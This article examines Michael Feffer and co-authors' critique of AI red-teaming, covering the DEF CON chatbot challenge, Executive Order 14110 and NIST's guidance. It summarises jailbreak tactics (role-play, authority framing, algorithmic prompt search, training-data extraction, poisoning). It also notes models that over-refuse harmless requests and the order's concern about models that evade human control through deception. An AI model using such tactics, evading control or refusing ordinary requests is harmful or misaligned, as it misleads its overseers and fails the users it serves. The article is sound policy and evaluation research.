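# Michael Feffer's critique of AI red-teaming and the policy debate over testing mandates

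## How red-teaming entered AI policy in 2023

In October 2023, President Biden signed *Executive Order 14110*, which called for federal guidelines on red-teaming, the practice of testing an AI system by probing it as an adversary would. The order also called for the developers of the most powerful models to report test results. In January 2024, *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) examined whether anyone had defined the practice well enough to write rules around it. Its first author, Michael Feffer, was then a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon University.

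### From war games to chatbots

Red-teaming is older than its name. *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, 2025) traces it to the Catholic Church's devil's advocates, military war games and the "tiger teams" that checked the reliability of aerospace vehicles. The US military was using the term by the 1960s, when a red team would play the Soviet Union against a blue team playing the United States. Some red teams don't attack anything, and instead build the best available case against a plan that everyone else likes, or assume that the plan has already failed and work backwards to the likely causes.

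Computer security adopted the attacking role. A security red team imitates an intruder and tries to get into a building or a network, while a blue team defends it. Penetration testing, a related practice, looks for exploitable weaknesses in a given target, whereas red-teaming in the strict sense tests the whole organisation, including its staff and procedures. One security practitioner told Singh and colleagues, "My job as a red-teamer was not to attack models." The practitioner saw the job as telling clients that they needed a risk assessment.

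This kind of exercise depends on a threat model, which states what harm the team is testing for, who might cause it and with what resources. A threat model usually makes it easy to tell whether the team succeeded, for example in getting into the payroll system.

The AI industry borrowed the term "red-teaming" and gradually extended it to testing that didn't simulate an attacker. The AI red team that Microsoft set up in 2018 looked for security holes and also for failures such as offensive or false content. In February 2022 DeepMind used a language model to generate test cases that would bring out bad behaviour. In April OpenAI described how experts had probed its image generator, DALL·E 2, for problems such as bias and disinformation. In August Anthropic reported on crowdworkers who had attacked its models, using their own judgement about what counted as harmful. By 2023 the most common form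 of AI red-teaming was typing prompts into a model, seeing what came back and adjusting. Practitioners called the prompts "attacks", a word that could cover anything from a criminal's request to a check for factual errors. As Singh and colleagues point out, OpenAI acknowledged in its GPT-4 documentation that "stress-testing" might be a better name for some of this work.

The term "red-teaming" was stretched because a chatbot can give dangerous advice to a person who asked an innocent question, whereas a payroll server mostly does harm when somebody breaks into it. "Nobody knows how to red-team for normal users," another practitioner told Singh and colleagues. Testing for that kind of failure is plainly worth doing, but it is a different activity from imitating an attacker and lacks the built-in test of success.

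### The DEF CON challenge

The most public red-teaming exercise of 2023 was the Generative Red Team Challenge, held in August in Las Vegas at DEF CON, the largest annual computer security convention. Its organisers were AI Village, a community of hackers and data scientists; SeedAI, a nonprofit that promotes access to AI; and Humane Intelligence, an AI testing organisation co-founded by Rumman Chowdhury.

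According to AI Village's *Generative Red Team Recap*, the organisers began planning the challenge after the 2022 DEF CON convention. They lost the few interested companies after ChatGPT's release put the industry on the defensive, and by the end of January 2023 they had decided to cancel. Austin Carson of SeedAI revived the plan with a trial event at the South by Southwest festival in March. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) liked the idea, and with its support, the companies agreed to take part. The final terms kept the models anonymous and delayed disclosure of any flaws until six months after the event. The White House announced the challenge on 4 May, and OSTP contributed technical expertise to its design.

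Eight companies supplied language models: Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Hugging Face, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and Stability AI. Scale AI built the testing platform. *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*, the organisers' announcement on Business Wire, describes the format. Each participant had 50 minutes at a laptop to complete as many of 21 challenges as possible. Each challenge required the participant to make a model fail in a specific way, such as revealing a hidden credit card number, getting a sum wrong, or asserting that some group of people is less valuable than others. Judges awarded points for successful submissions, and the three top scorers each won a graphics processor.

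According to the organisers' data in *Generative Red Team Challenge*, 2,244 participants held 17,469 conversations, containing 164,208 messages, over two and a half days. They submitted 6,384 conversations for grading, and graders accepted 2,702 (42 percent). Effort varied widely between challenges. The credit card challenge drew 2,350 conversations, while "overcorrection", in which players had to show a model answering inconsistently because it was overcompensating for a minority group, drew 191. The fifty-minute limit and the leaderboard probably pushed players towards whatever was quick to do and easy to prove.

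The organisers published their analysis in 2024, and OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024) reproduces the main findings. The tactics that worked best were asking the model to play a role or write a story, or simply sounding like an authority on the subject, all of which are hard to tell apart from ordinary use. According to ITPro Today's *Hackers Competed to Uncover AI Chatbots' Weaknesses. Here's What They Found*, the results showed that chatbots were rather hard to trick into breaking their own rules and very easy to lead into falsehoods. One contestant asked how Qatar's position as the world's biggest iron producer affected the world economy. Qatar is not a significant producer, but the chatbot answered with a remark about the country's large reserves of high-quality ore. The easiest failure to produce thus required no adversary,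 which is an awkward result for an event billed as red-teaming. ITPro Today reported Chowdhury's conclusion that companies and regulators should perhaps worry less about elaborate prompt hacks and more about chatbots that confirm their users' false beliefs.

The data also have a limit that the organisers acknowledged: some companies had supplied research models with little safety training, others had supplied systems with extra safeguards, and the outputs carried no company labels. This makes it hard to tell whose safeguards worked.

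On 29 August 2023, White House OSTP official Alan Mislove (2023) wrote in *Red-Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks* that the event had shown external red-teaming could work for AI at scale, though Mislove described the results in the same post as still under analysis. Mislove also hoped the data would show how well the companies' different safeguards had performed, but the anonymous, mismatched models made roughly that question hard to answer.

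The term "red-teaming" was entering policy before its users had agreed on what it meant. Singh, Blili-Hamelin and Metcalf (2023), in *Can We Red Team Our Way to AI Accountability?*, reported that the event's closing remarks included a broad discussion of why the exercise shouldn't be called "red-teaming". They also noted that red-teaming was the first accountability process mentioned in the voluntary agreement that the White House had recently reached with seven AI companies.

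### Executive Order 14110

President Biden signed the order on 30 October 2023. Section 3(d) defines AI red-teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". These flaws may be harmful or discriminatory outputs, unforeseen or undesirable behaviour, limitations, or risks of misuse. The testing "often" takes place in a controlled environment and in collaboration with developers, and dedicated red teams using adversarial methods carry it out "most often". Read literally, the definition requires neither adversarial methods nor anyone from outside the company.

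Section 4.1(a)(ii) left the details to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes voluntary technical guidance. NIST had 270 days, until 26 July 2024, to establish guidelines, including "appropriate procedures and processes", that would enable developers to conduct red-teaming tests. The guidelines did not have to cover AI used inside national security systems. The same clause called for NIST to work with the Department of Energy and the National Science Foundation to help provide testbeds, which are facilities for rigorous and repeatable testing.

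Section 4.2(a)(i) gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to require regular reports, under the Defense Production Act, from companies developing or intending to develop "dual-use foundation models". Section 3(k) defines these as broadly capable models with at least tens of billions of parameters that perform well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Its examples are helping non-experts to make weapons of mass destruction, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A model counts even if its developer has added safeguards against such uses. Until Commerce set its own technical criteria, the reporting requirement applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences.

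These companies had to report how their models performed in red-team tests based on NIST's guidance, and what they had done to improve the results. But the reporting duty was due to start in late January 2024, about six months before NIST's deadline. For the interval the order listed topics instead of methods. Companies were to hand over the results of any red-team testing they had conducted on four subjects:

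- lowering the barrier to biological weapons for non-state actors
- discovering software vulnerabilities and developing exploits for them
- using software or tools to influence real or virtual events
- the possibility of self-replication or propagation

The interim clause covers "any" testing a company has conducted, so a company that had run no such tests had no results to send. This is weaker than a requirement to red-team, which is how Singh and colleagues later described the order. Section 4.2 also did not make a model's release depend on the outcome of testing. The interim list is much narrower than the definition in Section 3(d), which counts discriminatory outputs as a flaw, because none of the four reporting topics concerns discrimination.

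A separate provision, Section 10.1(b)(viii)(A), asked for recommendations to federal agencies on external testing of the AI they use, including red-teaming of generative AI. This is the closest these provisions come to giving outsiders a role. In *AI Hacking in the White House's Executive Order*, a Center for Cybersecurity Policy commentary, Harley Geiger and Tanvi Chopra called the absence of independent researchers from the order glaring. They also noted that US law gives some protection to people who probe software for security holes in good faith, but that it was unclear whether this protection covered people who probe a chatbot for biased answers.

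Geiger, who had been a judge at DEF CON, and Chopra also read the definition broadly. Security professionals normally distinguish red-teaming from penetration testing, bug bounties (rewards for outsiders who report flaws) and automated scanning, but the order's wording arguably covers all of them. One developer might give a dozen virologists six months with an unrestricted model, while another asks its own staff to spend an afternoon trying to make a chatbot swear. Both efforts would fit Section 3(d) if they were structured.

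Feffer and colleagues listed questions that the definition leaves unanswered: which risks red-teaming can catch, who besides the developer should take part and with what resources, how testers should document and report their findings, and whether red-teaming is enough by itself to judge a model safe. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group backed by Microsoft, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, also acknowledged in an October 2023 paper that there was "a lack of clarity" about how to define red-teaming.

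### Objections in October 2023

Some of the criticism came before the order or within a day of it. The fullest version is a policy brief from the research institute Data & Society, whose researchers had attended DEF CON. Friedler, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *AI Red-Teaming Is Not a One-Stop Solution to AI Harms*, argue that red-teaming works when everyone can agree that something is a flaw, as with a leaked credit card number. An "unfair" answer meets that condition only if the parties have already agreed on a definition of fairness, which red-teaming cannot provide. Friedler and colleagues add that a red team can assess only the things it tries, so a clean result does not certify a system as safe.

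In their brief, Friedler and colleagues describe a related weakness in the DEF CON format. The organisers had fixed all 21 challenges in advance, so the exercise could not reveal a kind of failure that nobody had thought of. Some participants therefore doubted that it met the definition of red-teaming. (The brief's figure of more than 1,000 submissions for each challenge should be treated with care, because it implies a total over three times the one in the organisers' data.) Friedler and colleagues recommended using red-teaming alongside impact assessments, external audits and public consultation. They also recommended that outsiders get transparent access to the system, that testers state explicitly what they cannot assess, and that developers arrange the staff and money for fixes before testing starts.

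Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) complained that AI red-teaming had become too little like security work, whereas Data & Society worried that a technical exercise would crowd out social questions. Typing prompts at a finished chatbot does not test whether somebody can steal the model, poison its training data or plant a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes its behaviour. It also leaves out AI systems that are not language models. CSET credited Google and NVIDIA with describing broader practices of their own, but warned that smaller firms might lack the money or security staff to match them. It cautioned regulators that a testing requirement built on "red-teaming" without a common definition would be "wide open for interpretation".

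The two critiques differ on what better practice would look like. They agree that calling a test "red-teaming" guarantees very little, and that red-teaming is one part of a larger evaluation.

The day after the signing, Axios' *What Biden's plan to rely on ethical hacking for AI safety leaves out* carried similar objections. Brian Chen of Data & Society said that enthusiasm for red-teaming was sidelining other accountability tools, and Ranjit Singh, also of Data & Society, said that red teams were hard to use well when nobody had decided what the models should be allowed to share. Both had co-written the October brief, so their comments are not independent support for it. David Brumley, a Carnegie Mellon professor who also runs a security testing company, made the separate point that companies and policymakers should examine the algorithms and data inside the models instead of the outputs.

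Critics had already complained in print about vagueness when Feffer's paper appeared. Feffer and colleagues cite the Data & Society brief as an earlier argument for defining harms concretely and using other evaluations alongside red-teaming. The October critics had drawn on one large public event, interviews and what companies had chosen to publish about their methods. None of them had systematically compared the exercises and research papers described as red-teaming to see how much they differed.

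## What Feffer and his co-authors found and proposed

Feffer and colleagues compared six public red-teaming exercises and 104 research papers. The exercises covered Microsoft's Bing Chat, OpenAI's GPT-4, DeepMind's Gopher, Anthropic's Claude 1 and Claude 2, and the anonymous models at DEF CON. Two authors separately reviewed notes on every exercise and paper to identify common themes.

The first version of the paper, by Feffer, Anusha Sinha, Zachary Lipton and Hoda Heidari, appeared on 29 January 2024. By the second version, on 15 May, they had renamed the main categories in their survey and added two appendices, one on public comments to NIST and one on a workshop at Carnegie Mellon. A third version followed on 27 August, and the published paper of 16 October lists Wesley Deng as a fifth author. It won the best paper award at that month's AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES),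 according to AIhub's *Congratulations to the winners of the #AIES2024 best paper awards* (2024). The central argument rests on the exercises and research papers, which the authors had already analysed in January.

### Six exercises with little in common

The testers ranged from convention visitors and paid crowdworkers to subject experts and, for Gopher, another language model. Crowdsourced testers spent about 30 to 50 minutes on a task. The testing of GPT-4 and Claude 2, which drew on experts, ran for six or seven months before release. These figures measure different things, because any one expert may have worked for only a few days in six months. Even so, readers can learn very little from the word "red-teaming" about how much effort went into the testing.

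Feffer and colleagues argue that the time limits affected the findings. People with less than an hour chose attacks that worked quickly, so risks that take longer to expose may have gone untested. Most of the experts who tested GPT-4 came from universities and AI companies, so those communities' concerns probably got the most attention.

The instructions given to testers were also a problem. Testers who know exactly what to look for will tend to miss other problems, while those with almost no guidance may find things that have little to do with how people use the system. Feffer and his co-authors suggest combining a crowd of testers, given open-ended instructions and more resources, with experts who judge whether an output is really dangerous. None of the six organisers tried this combination.

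Organisers published examples of harmful output in half the cases. Anthropic released the most, a dataset of 38,961 attacks by crowdworkers from the exercise that the paper lists under Claude 1. No organiser disclosed complete costs, although the hourly pay of crowdworkers was sometimes public. The authors accept that publishing a working attack may help an attacker, but they see little risk in publishing a budget. Publishing one would also show outsiders whether they could afford to run such a test.

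Information about fixes was patchy. The methods that worked best at making later attacks harder were reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, and rejection sampling, in which the system generates several answers and returns the one that scores best. Nobody had yet tried some of the more ambitious proposals for Gopher.

None of the exercises led to a decision to withhold a model. Feffer and colleagues suspect a conflict of interest. They think an internal team will probably never recommend blocking its employer's product, and that an external team might, but usually can't enforce the recommendation. This is plausible, but six cases can't establish it. If a company quietly dropped a model after bad test results, the public would probably never have heard about it.

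The sample has other limits. All six exercises concerned language models, two came from the same company, and Bing Chat ran on a version of GPT-4. The authors could also study only what organisers had chosen to publish, so they can show that the public accounts lack detail but not that the testing lacked depth. In every case, red-teaming seemed to turn up harmful behaviour that more systematic methods had missed, which is the paper's best evidence that the practice is worth keeping.

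### The survey of 104 papers

For the survey, the authors searched five research databases for "red-teaming", "AI red-teaming", "jailbreak" and "LLM jailbreak". (A jailbreak is a trick for getting past a model's safety training.) They then sorted the papers by method and type of risk.

Red-teamers used four methods. In "brute-force" work, people write prompts and read the answers. In "brute-force + AI", language models help generate the test cases or find errors in the answers. In an "algorithmic search", a program keeps altering a prompt until something goes wrong. A "targeted attack" exploits a particular feature of the system, such as its training data or its poor handling of less common languages.

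The types of risk are harder to pin down. A "dissentive" risk is one whose seriousness depends on context, so that people may disagree about whether an output is acceptable. The authors' examples include hate speech, bloody images and answers to "how to build a bomb?" A "consentive" risk is one that they consider unacceptable in any context, such as leaking private information, revealing training data, or writing insecure code or material for phishing. The January version called these risks "subjective" and "objective". The new names left the totals unchanged:

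| Type of risk | All methods | Targeted attack | Algorithmic search | Brute-force + AI | Brute-force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dissentive | 69 | 19 | 12 | 23 | 15 |
| Consentive | 19 | 7 | 1 | 7 | 4 |
| Both | 14 | 2 | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| Neither | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| All papers | 104 | 28 | 14 | 42 | 20 |

Researchers also made different assumptions about what an attacker could do. Some assumed a person who could only type prompts, while others assumed someone who could poison the training data or had enough computing power to search for strings of characters that break a model's defences. A model might be safe against the first attacker but not the others, so a result means little unless the researchers state which attacker they assumed. They disagreed, too, about whose values should decide what counts as harmful. One benchmark in the survey measures alignment with Chinese values, while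 other work warns that most evaluations may reflect those of the English-speaking or Western world.

This is good evidence that practice varied, but Feffer and colleagues overstate the confusion when they write that researchers described all these methods as red-teaming. Two of their four search terms were about jailbreaks, and they included that literature because they judged its techniques to be similar in spirit. Some of the variety therefore comes from what they chose to count as red-teaming.

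They go further and conclude from the table that too much effort has gone into dissentive risks at the expense of consentive ones. They point out that clumsy attempts to fix dissentive risks have made models refuse harmless requests, such as a question about buying a can of Coke. These refusals are a real problem, but they result from bad fixes and don't show that researchers tested too much for dissentive risks.

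The counts also can't support the conclusion that consentive risks are neglected. They don't measure effort, since Anthropic's paper, with 38,961 attacks, counts the same as a paper by someone who tried a few prompts by hand. Including the 14 papers that studied both kinds of risk, 33 of the 104 looked at consentive risks, which is too many to call neglect. The search terms probably tilted the sample as well. People mostly write jailbreaks to get answers that a model would otherwise refuse to give, and many of those answers involve dissentive risks. A search for "privacy" or "data extraction" might have produced a different balance.

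The categories also don't sort risks by how dangerous they are. Feffer and his co-authors' examples of dissentive risk include a model's response to a request for a step-by-step plan to destroy humanity. Help with a biological weapon, the first topic on the executive order's interim reporting list, would presumably be dissentive too. Moving effort from dissentive to consentive risks could therefore mean less testing for mass-casualty weapons and more for phishing emails, which the authors surely don't want.

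The line between the categories is also blurry. In March 2024 the blogger levon003 (2024), in *Research paper*, objected that the supposedly objective risks all seem to depend on context too. A security instructor may want insecure code for a class, and a company may want a fake phishing email to train its staff. Feffer and his co-authors had changed the categories' names by May, though they may not have seen this post, and they concede that the distinction is a spectrum. It works reasonably well as a reminder to say why an output would be harmful, but it is too loose for deciding where research effort should go.

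The survey is more persuasive about what happens after researchers find a flaw. Wei and colleagues reported jailbreaks to OpenAI and Anthropic, but the flaws mostly persisted. Nasr and colleagues got ChatGPT to output its training data, told OpenAI, and published 90 days later. OpenAI made the attack harder and banned it in its terms of use only after the paper was out. Feffer and colleagues conclude that governments that make red-teaming a condition of release should also have a procedure for getting the problems fixed. A few anecdotes are enough to support this point, because a testing requirement alone doesn't oblige companies to fix what the tests find.

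### The comments to NIST

The executive order had left NIST to write guidelines for red-teaming. NIST (2023) asked the public for advice on 21 December. The deadline was 2 February 2024, four days after the first version of the paper appeared. Most commenters can't have had much time to use the paper, so where they agree with it, they probably reached the same conclusions independently.

Many companies and civil society groups agreed on the main point, that the order's definition was vague. They offered their own definitions and asked NIST for a standard one. Google wrote that people often used "red-teaming" as a "catch-all" for safety testing, which it called confusing and potentially counterproductive. The Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives, wanted global standards. Hugging Face pointed to its own definition, in which red-teaming prompts look like ordinary language.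 CSET repeated the argument from its earlier article that red-teaming should involve more than typing prompts.

Commenters disagreed, however, about who should do the testing and who should see the results. Mozilla and the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, favoured external red teams and publication. Google and Intel were more guarded. Their side wanted developers to have time to fix flaws before anyone reported them, and Google also stressed the legal difficulties of adversarial testing in sensitive areas. Such a delay is common in computer security, and Nasr and colleagues had allowed one themselves. The harder disagreement is about what happens after the delay and whether the developer gets to decide.

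Other submissions differ on questions that a common definition of red-teaming would leave open. The Future of Life Institute (2024), a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, wanted external red-teaming to be compulsory for dual-use foundation models. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS, 2024) said that outsiders should have the authority to choose the methods and scope of their tests, and asked NIST to set minimum resources for auditors. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) asked for guidance specific to each industry, arguing that many organisations lack the specialists and tools that a single framework might require.

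These comments are not a representative sample of opinion. Feffer and colleagues note that many individuals wrote mainly to object to companies training AI on artists' work, and that small companies often used their comments to advertise their products. They also misclassify at least one commenter, listing the Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, as a government agency. This matters little for the argument about definitions, but it makes their tally of who commented less reliable.

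The workshop took place in February 2024, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Supporting NIST's Development of Guidelines on Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024). The panels included people from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Hugging Face, and the published summary reports support for a working definition, common standards and tests of whole systems as well as individual models. Feffer and colleagues say this further validates their message, but it is weak independent confirmation because they hosted the event, Heidari moderated one panel and Lipton spoke on another.

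### What "security theater" means in the paper

Feffer and colleagues argue that presenting red-teaming, as publicly defined, as a cure for every possible risk "verge[s] on security theater", meaning measures that reassure people without making them much safer. They do not say that red-teaming as a whole fits this description, so their argument is milder than the paper's title. They add that companies may be using red-teaming and other methods effectively behind closed doors, and they consider the term a potentially useful "big-tent idea" for work on reducing harm.

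Feffer and his co-authors worry that a company's announcement that it has red-teamed a model could become a stamp of approval, with no details about what testers found or what the company fixed. The six exercises support this worry. If neither the goals nor the fixes are public, an outsider can't tell a thorough test from a token one.

The evidence does not show that red-teaming fails to make users safer, because Feffer and his co-authors did not compare the harm done by models before and after testing, or by models that had been through different kinds of test. Their concession about private practice also makes the claim hard to refute, because outsiders cannot distinguish a company that tests well in secret from one that tests badly. This is a fair reason to ask for disclosure, but not to assume that undisclosed testing is poor.

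Some of the paper's objections would still apply with full disclosure. Testing for offensive text won't reveal whether a model helps with phishing. Red-teaming also can't fix what the authors call algorithmic monoculture, in which many products share similar data and designs and so fail in the same way. They therefore want red-teaming to be one kind of evaluation among several.

### The question bank, applied to DEF CON

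The authors' main proposal is a question bank for organisers to use before, during and after an exercise. Beforehand, organisers should say which system they are testing, what threat model they are using, which vulnerability they are looking for, what would count as success and who is on the team. For the exercise itself, they should specify the testers' resources, instructions, access to the model and permitted methods. Afterwards, they should answer questions about documentation, resources used, success and fixes.

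Some of the questions are easy to answer for the DEF CON challenge, such as who the testers were, how long they had and what counted as success. But the first question, about the system, has no useful public answer because the organisers kept the models anonymous. The challenge also had no single threat model. Extracting a hidden credit card number suggests an attacker, while any user could be given a wrong answer to a sum.

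Feffer and colleagues also list four things that every report should contain at a minimum. DEF CON does unevenly on them:

1. Resources used. If all 2,244 participants took their full 50 minutes, they spent about 1,870 hours on testing. The organisers did not publish complete costs.
2. Success against goals set in advance. The organisers reported how many submissions the graders accepted. This measures how well the players did at the challenges, but not whether the event met its wider aims, such as showing which safeguards worked.
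3. Mitigations. Without company labels, a reader can't match a flaw to a model or check whether anyone fixed it.
4. Other evaluations of the same system. The companies had evaluated their models in other ways, but the anonymity makes it impossible to set those results beside the ones from DEF CON.

Anthropic's exercise with crowdworkers does better because Anthropic published the hourly pay, the attacks, and results on which training methods made the model harder to attack. But none of the six exercises fully meets even the first requirement, because none has complete public cost figures.

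The list would catch a good deal, but it has gaps. It doesn't require testers to name the serious risks they knowingly left out, although the authors recommend this elsewhere in the paper. The question bank includes who the testers were and what access they had, but the minimum list does not. The list also sets no standard for the goals, so a developer could set an easy goal, meet it and file a complete report.

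The authors call the question bank the start of a conversation and say that the public, as well as researchers and companies, should have a say in any final guidelines. They leave it to later work to test whether organisers can use the questions in practice and whether answering them leads to better tests.

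## How NIST, companies and researchers responded, 2024 to 2025

The paper's clearest link to federal officials was Carnegie Mellon's workshop in late February 2024, where one of the paper's authors and a senior NIST official both spoke. NIST later cited the paper in one publication, but another NIST document that does not cite it comes closer to following its advice.

### The workshop at Carnegie Mellon

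Elham Tabassi of NIST spoke first, about the agency's duties under the executive order. Tabassi had just become chief technology officer of the US AI Safety Institute, a new body within NIST. The institute had a consortium of more than 200 companies, universities and other organisations, and its subcommittees were to help develop the red-teaming guidelines.

Hoda Heidari, one of the paper's authors, then presented its findings on the six exercises. According to Carnegie Mellon University's March white paper, Heidari warned that vague goals can backfire. Organisers seem to keep the goals vague so that testers will explore every kind of risk, but testers may just explore whatever is easiest.

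Heidari also proposed criteria for the guidelines, written as questions and grouped, like the paper's question bank, into those for before, during and after an exercise. A few go further than the paper's four minimum reporting items. Organisers would say whether the testers' time and computing power realistically match those of a potential adversary, who can verify the findings, and whether a blue team will follow up with fixes.

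The panellists did not settle whether red-teaming has to be adversarial. Some worried that extreme material could distress testers. The policy panel suggested a body for reporting AI problems, modelled on the Computer Emergency Response Teams that handle security incidents, and said companies would need their own staff and procedures for disclosure.

The white paper calls for a working definition of red-teaming, common standards and tests of whole systems. It also concludes that the team's make-up matters and that market forces and regulation will influence how companies red-team. Its conclusions are sensible but mild, and it does not supply the definition it calls for. In Carnegie Mellon University's announcement of the white paper, *CMU Supports NIST Guidelines on Red Teaming for Generative AI*, Heidari said that significant questions remained about what red-teaming meant and how it related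 to conventional cybersecurity practice.

NIST therefore had direct access to the paper's argument about five months before its deadline. The white paper records no response from Tabassi to Heidari's proposals, so any influence can only be judged from what NIST wrote afterwards.

### The Generative AI Profile

NIST released a draft of its Generative AI Profile on 29 April 2024 and approved the final version on 25 July, the day before the order's deadline for red-teaming guidelines. The profile, titled *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024) and numbered AI 600-1, is a voluntary guide to managing the risks of generative AI. Its authors include Autio, Schwartz and Tabassi.

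NIST includes Feffer's paper in its reference list and links to it from the page where its discussion of red-teaming ends. This is the strongest evidence that the paper reached federal guidance.

That page completes a list of the kinds of red team an organisation might use: members of the public, experts, a combination of the two, or people working with AI. In a combined team, experts might check or modify the prompts that members of the public write. Feffer and his co-authors had suggested something similar, and NIST may have taken the idea from them. But the idea is fairly obvious, and NIST's reason for it, that qualified specialists can be hard to recruit, is different from theirs.

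The profile defines red-teaming more broadly than the order did, though many commenters had told NIST that the order's definition was too vague. NIST calls red-teaming "a structured testing exercise used to probe an AI system" for flaws, adds inaccurate answers to the order's examples of flaws, and omits the order's statement that dedicated teams using adversarial methods do most of the red-teaming. It also classes red-teaming as a form of "structured public feedback", alongside focus groups and field tests.

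The profile's suggested actions are more specific. NIST advises organisations to check that the people running red-teaming exercises are not also developing the model, to document the instructions they give to red-teamers, and to record how the results affected the release decision. It also recommends red-teaming against data poisoning and model extraction as well as harmful prompts, which partly addresses CSET's earlier complaint about testing with prompts alone.

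NIST also concedes that current testing before release may be inadequate or unsystematic, and that jailbreaking tests may not reveal whether a system is reliable. This fits the paper's argument that red-teaming should be one evaluation among several. But NIST's discussion of red-teaming sets no minimum for time, money or access, and a company could follow most of it without telling the public anything.

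### The draft guidance on misuse

NIST had written the profile under a different clause of the order from the one that called for red-teaming guidelines. It responded to the red-teaming clause with AI 800-1, which the AI Safety Institute issued as a first draft in July 2024 and a second in January 2025. The second draft, NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), covers the whole process of keeping people from using powerful models to cause deliberate harm, and red-teaming is the main subject of one of its 20 recommended practices.

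That practice is much more exact than anything in the profile. The purpose is to find out whether a realistic attacker could get past a model's safeguards, and the procedure runs roughly as follows:

1. The developer gives the red team a defined task, a measure of success and an incentive to succeed.
2. It chooses testers for their ability to do the task, taking account of their expertise, their independence from the developer and any conflicting incentives.
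3. It compares the team's expertise, time and resources with the attacker's. If the attacker would have more, the developer can compensate by giving the team extra access or by splitting a complex task into easier pieces.
4. It tells the team at least as much about the system as an attacker would know, and considers waiving terms of service and legal liability that might get in the team's way.

An afternoon spent trying to make a chatbot swear involves much less than a serious attacker would do. Even when tests find no problems, NIST suggests that developers leave a "margin of safety", because real attackers may have more time and knowledge than the testers did and may learn new tricks after release. If a developer can't adequately manage the risk, NIST advises it to decide whether to modify or delay the release.

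The records NIST suggests keeping also match most of the paper's minimum list. They include the team's time and resources and how well it achieved its goal, while other NIST practices cover the safeguards adopted and separate tests of the model's abilities. NIST adds the team's composition and level of access, which the paper's list omits.

Yet none of the draft's 111 endnotes cites the paper. The similarities could have come from the workshop, but it is at least as plausible that NIST reached the same ideas independently, since security teams were using threat models and preset goals long before 2024 and NIST has many security specialists.

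In any case, the draft would not have resolved the paper's concerns about secrecy. NIST recommends regular public reports on testing, but companies may keep the detailed records for internal use or show sensitive ones only to national security authorities. The guidance also leaves out accidental harm, so it offers little help with cases like the chatbot that agreed with a DEF CON contestant about Qatar's iron. Its glossary repeats the order's broad definition of red-teaming, which fits poorly with the precise procedure in the main text.

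### After the order

President Trump rescinded the order, in which Feffer and colleagues had counted eight mentions of red-teaming, on 20 January 2025. The rescission removed the instruction to write red-teaming guidelines and the requirement that companies report the results of tests based on them.

The Generative AI Profile was already final and had always been voluntary, so it could remain in use without the order. The misuse guidance, the more useful of NIST's two accounts of red-teaming, was still a draft, out for a second round of public comment. Besides the order, NIST had based it on the National AI Initiative Act and a presidential memorandum of October 2024.

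NIST had also held a red-teaming exercise in 2024 but reportedly did not publish its report on the exercise. That is unfortunate, because NIST itself urged developers in its draft to share the methods and results of their tests.

### Practice, labour and the public

Companies and outside researchers also responded to doubts about red-teaming. Members of Microsoft's red team, for example, published lessons from testing 100 generative AI products. That is far more testing than Feffer and his co-authors could examine from public accounts, and it supports their concession that companies may do serious work privately. But Microsoft was reporting on its own tests, so the account doesn't show whether an internal team would ever recommend blocking its employer's product.

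Tarleton Gillespie and co-authors argue that better technique matters less than whose values define harm and who does the labour of testing. This points to a gap in the paper's four reporting items, which a company could complete without explaining how it chose its definition of harm or protected its testers from disturbing material.

Data & Society's 2025 report stressed public participation, while a CSET workshop summary from the same year focused on measurement, scope, transparency and incentives. These concerns overlap a good deal with Feffer's. Both organisations had been criticising red-teaming since October 2023, before his paper existed, so the overlap is weak evidence of its influence.

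### Feffer's 2025 paper

Three of the 2024 authors, Sinha, Feffer and Heidari, made a more definite proposal in *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025), which argues that AI red-teaming should develop as a specialised branch of cyber red-teaming.

They start from a comparison of 99 papers on AI red teams and 69 on cyber red teams, taken from an earlier review that the three wrote with others. Every AI paper described an attack on an AI component, and none of the cyber papers did. The AI papers did not cover planning, scanning the target, analysing its vulnerabilities or exploiting its ordinary software, all of which are standard stages of a security engagement.

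Part of this split probably comes from how the reviewers sorted the literature, since a paper counts as AI red-teaming mostly because it attacks an AI model. Researchers may also plan their tests without writing about it. But the complete absence of planning from 99 papers is hard to attribute to these factors alone, and it is consistent with the 2024 paper's findings about vague threat models.

The split matters because most AI products are models embedded in ordinary software, and attackers will target whichever part is weakest. A team that tests only the model may miss an easy attack through the software, while a conventional security team may not know how to attack the model. Components that are safe separately can also be unsafe when combined. The workshop had already recommended testing whole systems, and the 2025 paper explains more fully why.

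Sinha and colleagues want AI red teams to agree on rules of engagement before a test, as security testers do. These rules set out the scope, the threat model, legal protections for testers and the terms for disclosing findings. They cover much of the same ground as the 2024 question bank. Unlike the question bank, which organisers use to explain their choices, rules of engagement are an agreement between the testers and the organisation they test, and each side can hold the other to it.

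The authors also want more realistic threat models. They repeat the criticism that jailbreak research often ignores whether an attacker could get the same information from a web search. If the attacker could, a successful jailbreak may look alarming but make very little difference to safety.

The 2024 paper recommended that governments plan for fixing the problems that red teams find. The 2025 paper proposes coordinated vulnerability disclosure, in which researchers report a flaw privately and publish it after the affected companies have had time to respond. After Nasr and colleagues reported their ChatGPT attack to OpenAI, Google released models with the same weakness. Sinha and colleagues think better coordination might have prevented this. They also say developers should permit publication after a grace period, an issue on which commenters to NIST had disagreed.

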